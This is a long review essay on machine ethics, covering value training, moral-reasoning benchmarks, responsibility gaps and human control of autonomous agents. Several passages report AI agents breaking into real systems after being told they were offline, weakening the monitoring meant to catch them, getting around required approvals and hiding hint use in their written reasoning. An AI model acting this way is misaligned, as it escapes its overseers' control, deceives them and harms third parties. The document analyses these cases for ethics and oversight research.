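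MedEthEx, a hybrid system from 2006, gave advice on problems such as a patient's refusal of treatment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains how it worked. A medical ethicist scored the possible responses in a set of cases on four duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also marked the response she thought right overall. The program then searched for a decision rule that reproduced all her choices from her scores, and applied that rule to new cases. It needed one definite answer for each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it predicted what one particular ethicist would advise.

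### How language models acquire values

Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that ordinary language-model training turned out to be enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. Until recently, many researchers expected that a machine with moral understanding would need a moral theory written into its program or a new way of learning values from people.

That training begins with an enormous amount of text, which includes advice columns, court judgments and novels, so the model learns how people argue about right and wrong. Developers then show human raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts the raters' choices. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

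P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Finally, they adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

If 70% of raters prefer an answer that advises a man to tell his dying mother the truth, and 30% prefer one that advises him to spare her, the reward model will score the first answer about 0.85 higher. If developers then train the language model hard to get high scores, it will recommend telling the truth nearly every time, even though 30% of raters preferred the other answer. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's preferences in this way still relies on moral theory, because somebody has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. These decisions are harder to see than a written rule.

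Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, does use written rules. Developers write a list of principles, which might cover anything from privacy to accepting correction by people. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and an AI judge, also guided by them, replaces many of the human raters. The method is a large-scale hybrid, because people choose the principles but the model learns from many examples what those principles require.

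Both methods reward answers that a judge approves of. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that talk of human rights and universal principles therefore earns high rewards whether or not the model has internalized those principles. If they are right, training could make a model very good at sounding moral without giving it moral principles, and an ordinary test of its answers would not reveal the difference.

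### Acting, and having moral concepts

AI agents send emails and delete files. Whether these are intentional actions in Semler's sense depends on what causes them, and an agent's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of those causes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions along with a hint at the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

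The evidence for moral concepts is better because researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work on moral foundations, which are broad categories of moral concern such as care, fairness and loyalty. Researchers can identify these categories from a model's internal activity with a simple formula, especially in its middle layers. So the models sort situations by moral category internally, even without being explicitly trained to.

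That is much of what it means to have a concept, though a model might contain the information without using it when it decides. Schacht and Lanquillon went further, in work cited in a review by Kasat and colleagues. They switched off parts of a model and found clusters of neurons specialised for particular moral foundations. But using a concept accurately also means using it consistently, and the same review describes models whose concrete judgments contradict the abstract principles they endorse.

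### Noticing what matters

An agent must notice moral reasons before it can respond to them. Most tests make this too easy because they leave out details that a system would otherwise have to sort through. For example, a short story about a nurse who finds a colleague stealing morphine omits the weather, the ward's staffing problems and other details of the shift, so the system doesn't have to pick out the theft from among them.

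Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested models on ready-made stories and on new ones that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant details. The models generally did better than people without philosophical training on the ready-made stories, but several did significantly worse than people on the new ones.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of a situation before and after it was altered in ways that should make no moral difference. The alterations changed how many features the models listed but not the moral content of the lists. This suggests that irrelevant detail affects how finely a model divides its answer more than which considerations it identifies. Both results could be true, since a model may list the same considerations each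 time and still miss one that a person would spot.

### Weighing reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, at least 20 per dilemma, and weighted them from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. Another language model checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets. The benchmark doesn't require a particular verdict, because thoughtful people could reach different ones.

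The models were good at avoiding harmful advice and much worse at explaining how competing considerations relate to each other. GPT-5 met 85% of the criteria about harm but 52% of those about weighing considerations logically. Claude Opus 4.1 met 83% and 43%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 80% and 27%. The highest score for weighing considerations was 65%, from a version of Qwen3. Skill at mathematics and programming did not predict the results.

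These scores probably understate the models' abilities. For closed models such as GPT-5, generally only summaries of their reasoning were available to score, and these may leave out steps. Experts also wrote 500-word analyses of 30 of the cases as examples of high-quality reasoning, which averaged 0.53 out of a possible 1. Analyses by a second group of experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55.

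Zhu and Lazar went further and argued that the test had asked people and models to do different things. The philosophers had written lists of considerations, while the models had written essays. When Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to write lists for 100 of the cases, the models covered most of what the philosophers had listed. Four of them did as follows:

| Model | Share of the philosophers' list that the model's own list covered | Score for the model's essay |
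|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model | 86.2% | 53.5 |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. After these were reworded, the average essay score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This shows that the original scores depended partly on the philosophers' phrasing. It is weaker evidence that the models weigh reasons well. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' list than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays were far worse, so making a list must be much easier than writing a good essay. After the rewording, a model as small as Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models can reason about such cases better than people thought. The reworded criteria may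 instead be so general that nearly any competent essay meets them. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also proposed the new wording, though Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it.

Zhu and Lazar accept that a model might do well on such lists but fail in a messier setting, and that their results don't show whether it judges for the right sort of reasons.

### Changing the answer, but only for a reason

Semler's Aleks must be able to change his route because a bystander would be hurt, but he should not change it just because somebody described the two routes in a different order. Language models have often failed the second requirement.

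Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models do not hold up. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so a model could reverse its advice when asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous.

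Asking a model to reason explicitly doesn't reliably help. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compares 14 models on variants of the trolley problem and finds that such prompts often made the models more decisive but also made them disagree more.

People are inconsistent too, as their answers to the switch and push versions of the trolley problem show. But unlike the labels "(A)" and "Case 1", flipping a switch and pushing someone differ in ways that might matter morally.

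Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed better tests in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they want evaluators to give models unfamiliar cases, since the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them are already in the models' training data. In one case, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that matches patterns might mistake this for incest and object.

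Under the proposal, evaluators would also vary each case in many ways, some morally relevant and some not. For example, a lie to one's wife may become acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence, but thinks that future ones might.

### Understanding, and the remaining conditions

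Language models do well on several of Hills's signs of moral understanding. They can follow an explanation of why lying is wrong, rephrase it, and extend it to a new case. They can also do this using theories that contradict each other. In a companion test to *MoReBench*, models had to reason within five ethical theories. They averaged 66% for Kant's theory and 65% for utilitarianism, but 57% for a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people.

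A philosophy lecturer can also argue for any of these theories, but she usually has views of her own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a main difficulty in testing models: their answers may come from several incompatible standpoints rather than a stable one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the user's perceived identity. If a model gives a conservative one reason against cheating and a progressive another, it may be tactful, or it may have no reason of its own. It is hard to call such a model's values its own in Gudmunsen's sense, and its developers also chose much of what shaped them.

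The behavioural tests described here can't show whether a language model feels anything, so they can't establish that one meets Himma's or Véliz's conditions, and nobody has a way to punish one in the sense Sparrow requires. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could respond to messages, act on a timer and rewrite their own instructions, so they probably qualify as moral agents under Floridi and Sanders's conditions, which are the easiest to meet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

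### The Moral Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a version of this test limited to conversations about morality. To make the test depend less on conversational skill, they suggested showing the judge descriptions of pairs of morally significant actions, one performed by a person and the other by a machine, with all identifying details removed.

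They doubted their own test because a machine might fail it by behaving noticeably better than people do. They considered a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if the judge picks the human more often. Even this standard may be too low, because people often behave badly and tolerate harmful decisions less from machines than from each other.

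Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both kinds of test with GPT-4, now an old model. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and the other came from the best answers of 68 undergraduates. Before participants knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, but no more compassionate. They were then told about the machine and asked to identify its passages, and 80% of them were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because participants recognized its answers by their higher quality.

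Later work by Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with an expert ethicist, a harder standard than undergraduates. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of the ethicist, who wrote the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

Ratings like these depend on who people think wrote the answers. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two even older models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They tended to agree less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them. Yet in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge, they agreed more with the machines' answers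 than with people's.

These experiments measure how convincing moral writing is. They help predict whose advice people will take, but a good speechwriter would also do well in them. None of them used the version of the moral Turing test that Allen, Varner and Zinser designed to avoid relying on conversation, in which the judge compares the actions of people and machines.

An older alternative used expert judges. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson asked five ethicists whether they agreed with the decisions of their program GenEth. Winfield and colleagues report agreement of between 75% and 100%, depending on the subject. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind, a decision that is also hard for people.

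### Reasoning or rhetoric?

A model that writes a good moral argument might be responding to reasons, or it might only have learned what good moral arguments sound like. Kasat and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he can't afford. They classified the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment through respect for law to universal principles.

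About half of human adults reason mostly at stage 4 of Kohlberg's stages of moral development, where law and social order come first. But 86% of the models' responses were at stages 5 and 6, and this share was similar across dilemmas and varied little with model size. Kasat and colleagues think real reasoning would vary more with the problem, as people's does.

That doesn't follow. A person who sincerely believed in universal principles would also appeal to them in every dilemma, and we would call her principled. There is also little reason to expect a machine to pass through the same stages as a child. The result is as consistent with good moral reasoning as it is with ventriloquism.

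The more troubling finding is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. But the method behind this finding is debatable, because Kohlberg graded people's reasons and not their choices. People at stage 1 and stage 6 might both decide to steal the drug in his Heinz dilemma. Reasons and choices matched fairly well in most of the models, and the gap was smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning.

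Functionalists define a mental capacity by what a system does. On this view, a machine that notices moral reasons, gives them suitable weight and changes its conduct when they change is responding to reasons, however it learned to do so. In the same way, someone who could imitate good chess in every possible position would be good at chess. Semler's account of the capacities is close to functionalism, though Véliz would still deny that such a machine cares.

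But functionalists also need more evidence than good essays. A chess player who can only imitate famous openings will lose once the game moves past them, and a model that knows only famous dilemmas will probably fail in a similar way on unfamiliar ones. Functionalists and sceptics can therefore agree on which tests to run, even if they would describe a success differently.

### What would tell them apart

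Stability under rewording is one such test, but it isn't enough, because a model that forbids everything is perfectly stable. Suppose an agent must decide whether to send a widow a final demand for an unpaid invoice. Its decision should change if the bank records show that she has already paid. It should not change if the invoice is blue. A simple measure would subtract one rate of change from the other:

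R = P(decision changes after a relevant change) − P(decision changes after an irrelevant change)

With invented numbers, four agents might score as follows:

| Agent | Changes after a relevant change | Changes after an irrelevant change | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sends the letter | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reacts to reasons and to wording | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |
| Reacts only to reasons | 100% | 0% | 1 |

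Evaluators would need to test changes that ought to reverse the decision, and check that it changed in the right direction. They would also need to agree on which changes are relevant. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that current research has addressed this problem least. Most tests measure whether a model's answers match human values such as fairness, and few measure whether it can work out which norm applies in a particular context. There is no good collection of expert answers for checking whether a model has identified the right norm.

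Agreement between a model's moral judgments and its actions would be still better evidence. An evaluator could ask a model whether a company may threaten a widow over a bill she has paid. In a separate session, the evaluator could give the same model the company's accounts, an email tool and an instruction to collect every debt by Friday. If the model condemns the threat in the first session but sends it in the second, its moral reasoning doesn't govern its conduct. Kasat and colleagues compared models' justifications with their choices, but the choices were only text and had no consequences for the models.

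The 2026 incidents provide a rough version of this test, and the results are mixed. The Anthropic model that attacked less often once it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack appeared to be responding to a reason, and the evidence is its behaviour rather than an essay it wrote. But Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence. A careful person would have stopped at the first serious doubt, because harming a real company would be far worse than pausing to check.

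## Whether machines should be given moral decisions, and who answers for them

Current AI agents recognise some moral reasons and miss others, so it would be rash to hand them every moral decision. It is less clear whether people should build machines to make moral decisions at all. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the reasons researchers had given for building them and finds none good enough. It calls for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) defends the project, though only for some machines in some settings. The dispute is about what Moor called explicit ethical agents, which weigh moral considerations themselves, and not about devices such as cash machines that are built to pay out the right amount.

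### Do some jobs need a moral machine?

Supporters of moral machines often call them inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home has to be gentle, but it doesn't have to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI program, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, but the operator still decides what to do.

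Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs no morals and that something being inevitable is no reason to welcome it. But they say that people can't always make the final decision, because there is no time to consult anyone when a car is about to crash. The car is a weak example, since braking is nearly always the best response and takes no moral judgment. AI agents are a better example. In 2018 it was reasonable to expect that software like Corti would advise people, who would then act, but agents now send emails themselves, sometimes with no person involved. People have given machines moral roles, often without meaning to. Doing so still isn't inevitable, because a firm can insist on approving every email.

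Another reason for building moral machines is to stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, but nobody proposes giving either machine morals. They also worry that calling a safe robot "moral" encourages users to believe it cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is sometimes not enough. A robot that only avoids causing harm won't pull anyone out of a river. A robot nurse with one dose and two patients who need it has to choose whose safety to put first. If a patient refuses her medicine, the safest course may be to make her take it, but that would override her right to choose. They think a machine needs moral judgment in such cases if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

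That condition rules out more than it seems to. A hospital can write rules for scarce medicine in advance, and a robot whose patient refuses a pill can call a nurse. But somebody has to decide when the robot should call, because nurses will stop coming if it calls about every refusal. Designers can set a threshold, but it will fail in cases they didn't foresee.

Supporters argue that complex machines will meet many such cases, and so need judgment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict the settings machines work in. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its moves, but this endangered nobody because it could only play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone. The equivalent for driverless cars would be zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this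 would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else.

In 2021 the claim that driverless cars would be safer was largely a forecast. Waymo's injury record is now good evidence for it, although the cars achieved that record within a defined operating domain. The record is hardly any evidence for cars that reason morally, because nobody has shown that Waymo's cars needed moral reasoning to achieve it.

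Experience with AI agents is awkward for both sides. Restricting the setting is harder than it was for AlphaGo, since an agent with an email account can reach almost anyone. Even a closed setting can leak. Anthropic told models that they were offline, and they broke into real systems. Those models' ability to discuss right and wrong at length didn't prevent the break-ins.

A machine with moral judgment might also refuse to help people do wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser won't let it start. They conclude that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan reply that the breathalyser can't consider her reasons at all, while a moral machine at least might. They are right, but people can lie to a machine that considers reasons. A drunk driver who was in no danger could tell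 the car the same story, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested obeyed people who had no authority over them.

### Would machines judge better than people?

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. It wouldn't get tired or favour its friends. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots could behave better than soldiers, who sometimes rape and pillage.

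Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone could tell whether a machine's judgment was better, because people don't agree on a standard of moral truth. They add that good judgment may require emotions. They also say that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them, a loss the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling.

Formosa and Ryan compare a driver who has a split second to react, and so acts on instinct, with a car that has time to take moral considerations into account. They say that one can prefer the car without believing in objective moral truths. That preference depends on the car having decent principles, since fast reasoning from bad ones could be worse than instinct. Another concern is deskilling, where people get worse at moral decisions because machines make them instead. Formosa and Ryan think it would be perverse to keep making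 worse decisions just to stay in practice, and that people would still get practice with their friends and families.

The evidence since then doesn't settle whether people or machines judge better, but it weakens Gips's hope that machines would be consistent, because relabelling the options can change a language model's moral choice. Deskilling also matters more than Formosa and Ryan allow, because somebody has to check the machine, and a nurse who hasn't decided a hard case for ten years may not notice when the robot gets one wrong.

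Public trust is the weakest reason for building moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think it is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also expect people to trust it. Formosa and Ryan admit that moral judgment could make a machine harder to predict, since a bomb that might not explode when it detects a child is less predictable than one that simply explodes. A care robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust is not a reason for or against moral machines in general.

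Research on artificial moral agents is easier to defend than their commercial use. According to Formosa and Ryan, the developers of MedEthEx say it revealed a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. A machine used only in a laboratory does not deskill anyone, and the proposed moratorium would have covered only commercial products.

### Leaving it to the law and the owner

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni think machines rarely need moral judgment. A driverless car doesn't have to decide whether speeding is wrong, because legislators have already decided. Where the law leaves a choice, the car can follow its owner's values. An "ethics bot" would infer these from what she buys and does. If she buys recycled paper and gives money to a conservation group, the bot would set her car to turn off its engine at stops. In the very rare crash where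 the car must hurt somebody, the Etzionis would have the car choose at random and no-fault insurance pay.

Obeying the law, and following the owner's preferences where the law leaves a choice, suits most of what a car does. When Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, they had failed to follow instructions, and moral philosophy wouldn't have helped. The approach works less well when the car overtakes a cyclist. The law sets a minimum gap, but a wider one may be safer, and the cyclist bears much of the risk, so consulting the owner's preferences is odd. The Etzionis say that if society leaves a choice to individuals, it has decided that the choice isn't truly harmful. But legislators have probably never considered most of the settings in a car's software.

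The law settles fewer of an AI agent's choices, so the owner's preferences matter more. For example, a firm's letter threatening a widow with court may be legal. An agent might learn from the firm's old emails either that the firm treats people this way or that it doesn't.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues ask how much control people can safely give up. They rank agents by what the language model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths that developers wrote, picks tools, and decides whether to continue. They would rule out only fully autonomous agents, which write and run their own code beyond any limits that people set in advance.

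"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" considers how giving agents more control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency. It finds that some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. An agent allowed to make purchases from a bank account could also empty it, and steps that are harmless one at a time may be harmful together. The paper also describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error.

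People are dangerous too, so handing over control sometimes reduces the risk. Waymo's cars, for example, injure far fewer people than human drivers do. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that these cars aren't fully autonomous in their sense, but then they can't rely on a general rule that risk grows with autonomy and have to explain what is special about the highest level. The ability to write code can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Code writes and runs code under limits that its users set.

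The special danger is that an agent may be able to remove its own limits. OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring that was supposed to catch them, and a person can't reliably stop an agent that can rewrite whatever is meant to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over a general intelligence, though some hope a fully autonomous one would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy, and their case on this narrower point is strong.

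### The responsibility gap

When a machine makes the decision, it may be unclear who should answer for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people usually settle this. If somebody uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Instructions, written or not, tell users what to expect and so pass control to them.

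A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. It learns by trial and error, so it is bound to make some mistakes. In outline, the argument is:

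1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. The machines aren't responsible either.
4. Therefore nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, adds that it is wrong to fight a war with weapons if nobody can justly answer for the deaths they cause. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. Its makers had warned that it might attack the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose its targets. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be fully responsible. He thinks that killing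 people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin.

Sparrow concludes armies shouldn't use these weapons. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines and will have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

### A train, a car and an AI agent

Whether anyone has enough control over a machine to answer for what it does depends on the machine. An unattended metro train follows rules that people wrote. If it drags a passenger whose coat is caught in the doors, investigators can find out whether a sensor failed, the rule was bad or a controller reset the alarm without looking. Each of these causes can be traced to a person or a company, so there is no gap in responsibility.

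The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street is a harder case, because presumably nobody at the company foresaw that exact accident. But people there had let the car move after a collision without anyone checking what had happened, and they could have foreseen that this would sometimes go badly. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but it seems to be the main one, because people can be responsible for taking a risk with other people's safety even if they couldn't have known who would get hurt or how.

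Matthias also expected that useful machines would have to keep learning while they worked. Today's language models mostly learn before release and stay the same until the next version, so companies can test each version before releasing it. Agents that can edit their own instructions, such as those on OpenClaw, are closer to the learning lift he described.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies are behind an AI agent. Suppose an agent handling a firm's invoices sends a threatening letter to a widow who has already paid. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and the firm told it to sort out the invoices. If the firm let the agent send letters unchecked, it took that risk. But suppose the firm required approval for every letter and the agent got around the requirement. The builder may then blame the model, and the model's developer may have no explanation,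 just as OpenAI had none for its own agents. Any of these companies might have prevented the harm, yet perhaps none was careless enough to deserve much blame.

### Ways to fill the gap

Schulzke thinks, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that armies can solve the problem through the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people. The officer in Sparrow's story needn't take all the blame, because others approved the aircraft and decided how the army would use it.

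*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent idea. One could support this by arguing that if the aircraft really makes its own decisions, it deserves the blame, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people behind it. But Sparrow can again reply that child soldiers make decisions without being fully to blame for them.

People can also assign the cost of an accident without blaming anyone. Formosa and Ryan note that a dog's owner may have to pay when it bites, even though she can't fully control it. They cite a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses a driverless car should pay a tax or an insurance premium to cover the harm these cars do. Luck partly determines whose car crashes, so charging only that car's user would be unfair.

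Insurance would pay the hospital bills, but a grieving family may also want to see somebody punished. Danaher calls this unmet wish a retribution gap. The wish is understandable, but if nobody did anything wrong, punishing someone would be unjust. A more serious problem is that a rich company may find it cheaper to pay for injuries than to prevent them. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap will stay open unless governments take on the biggest technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

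*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that someone could agree in advance to answer for an autonomous weapon, in return for the prestige of a high office. Agreeing wouldn't give her any more control over the weapon, so she might just be a willing scapegoat. But the agreement could help prevent harm, because a general who must answer for a weapon has a strong reason to reject one that nobody has tested properly.

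Sparrow's argument against deployment is most convincing for weapons, whose purpose is to kill, and much less convincing for cars. Suppose a city could replace its human drivers with self-driving cars that killed a fifth as many people, but some of those deaths would be nobody's fault. If the city kept its human drivers, there would more often be somebody to blame, but five times as many people would die.

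### When the nearest person takes the blame

People often fill a responsibility gap by blaming whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Sparrow also saw that an army could make sure somebody always answers for an autonomous weapon by punishing the officer who sent it, but that it would sometimes punish him for things he couldn't control.

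After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged only the safety driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was at fault. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, a decision in which the driver had no say.

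Giving a person the final decision doesn't always make it fair to blame them. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to show which aircraft are probably hostile. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he has to rely on the display. Similarly, an office worker who must approve a thousand of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. If she approves the letter to the widow, most of the blame belongs to the employer who designed her job. It is fair to blame her only if she could have known what the agent was about to do and had the time and the power to stop it.

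### Whose risks should a machine take?

If a machine isn't responsible for its own decisions, it must be making them on somebody's behalf. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose. A driverless car might act for its user, or for those who control many cars at once, such as the designers or a regulator acting for society. Thoma shows that what the machine should do can depend on whom it acts for, even when everyone agrees on how bad each outcome would be.

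Suppose a rescue centre has one team and two accidents. The team will certainly save one person if it goes to the first. If it goes to the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, an average of 1.5 lives. A machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose the second. Many people would rather save one person for certain, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. A machine that stands in for a human coordinator, who may face such a choice once in her life, should therefore be able to choose the safer option.

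A designer, however, may be settling a hundred of these choices at once. Always playing safe saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. In that case, playing safe looks unreasonable.

Thoma gives a similar example with cars. A car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people if it changes lanes. A driver might stay in her lane to avoid any risk of killing two. But across 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill about 300 people, and changing lanes would kill about 200.

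These results depend partly on the numbers. If the chance of saving three people were 34%, gambling would save an average of 1.02 lives per rescue, but over 100 rescues it would do worse than playing safe about 46% of the time. The centre would need about 27,000 rescues to be 99% sure that gambling would do better.

Thoma also assumes that the outcomes are independent, but a fleet's outcomes may not be. Cars that run the same software can fail together, as many of Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut. If a single hidden fault determined the outcome of all 100 rescues, gambling would save either 300 people or nobody, and playing safe would look sensible again.

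Both answers have drawbacks. If cars stand in for their users, cautious settings will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. If they stand in for society, companies and governments will control choices that individuals used to make, and a user may have to live with the memory of a death that her own choice would have avoided. Thoma adds that this makes it harder to share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet, or to blame a designer for the extra deaths that users' caution causes.

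A sensible way to decide whose preferences a machine should follow is to ask who bears the risk. Pedestrians have no say in a car owner's preferences, so society should set the risks that cars impose on them, and the company and the regulator should answer for the settings. An AI agent that collects a firm's debts can give customers as much time to pay as the firm likes, because the delay risks only the firm's money. If the agent threatens a customer, the customer bears the risk, so the firm's preferences are not enough to justify the threat.

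## Design and oversight at each level of autonomy

To be accountable for a machine, people need some control over it. If they had to approve every action, though, the machine would be of little use, so designers need a standard of control that a machine can meet while it works unsupervised.

### Meaningful human control

The best-known standard comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons but disagreed about what it meant. Some said a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition that doesn't require this and was also meant to work for cars and care robots. It has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

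Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and would behave differently if those reasons were different. A system can give the right answers without tracking. One image classifier seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

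Tracing means that the system's conduct leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands what it can do, and realises that others may rightly blame her for the results. She needn't be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits somebody, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

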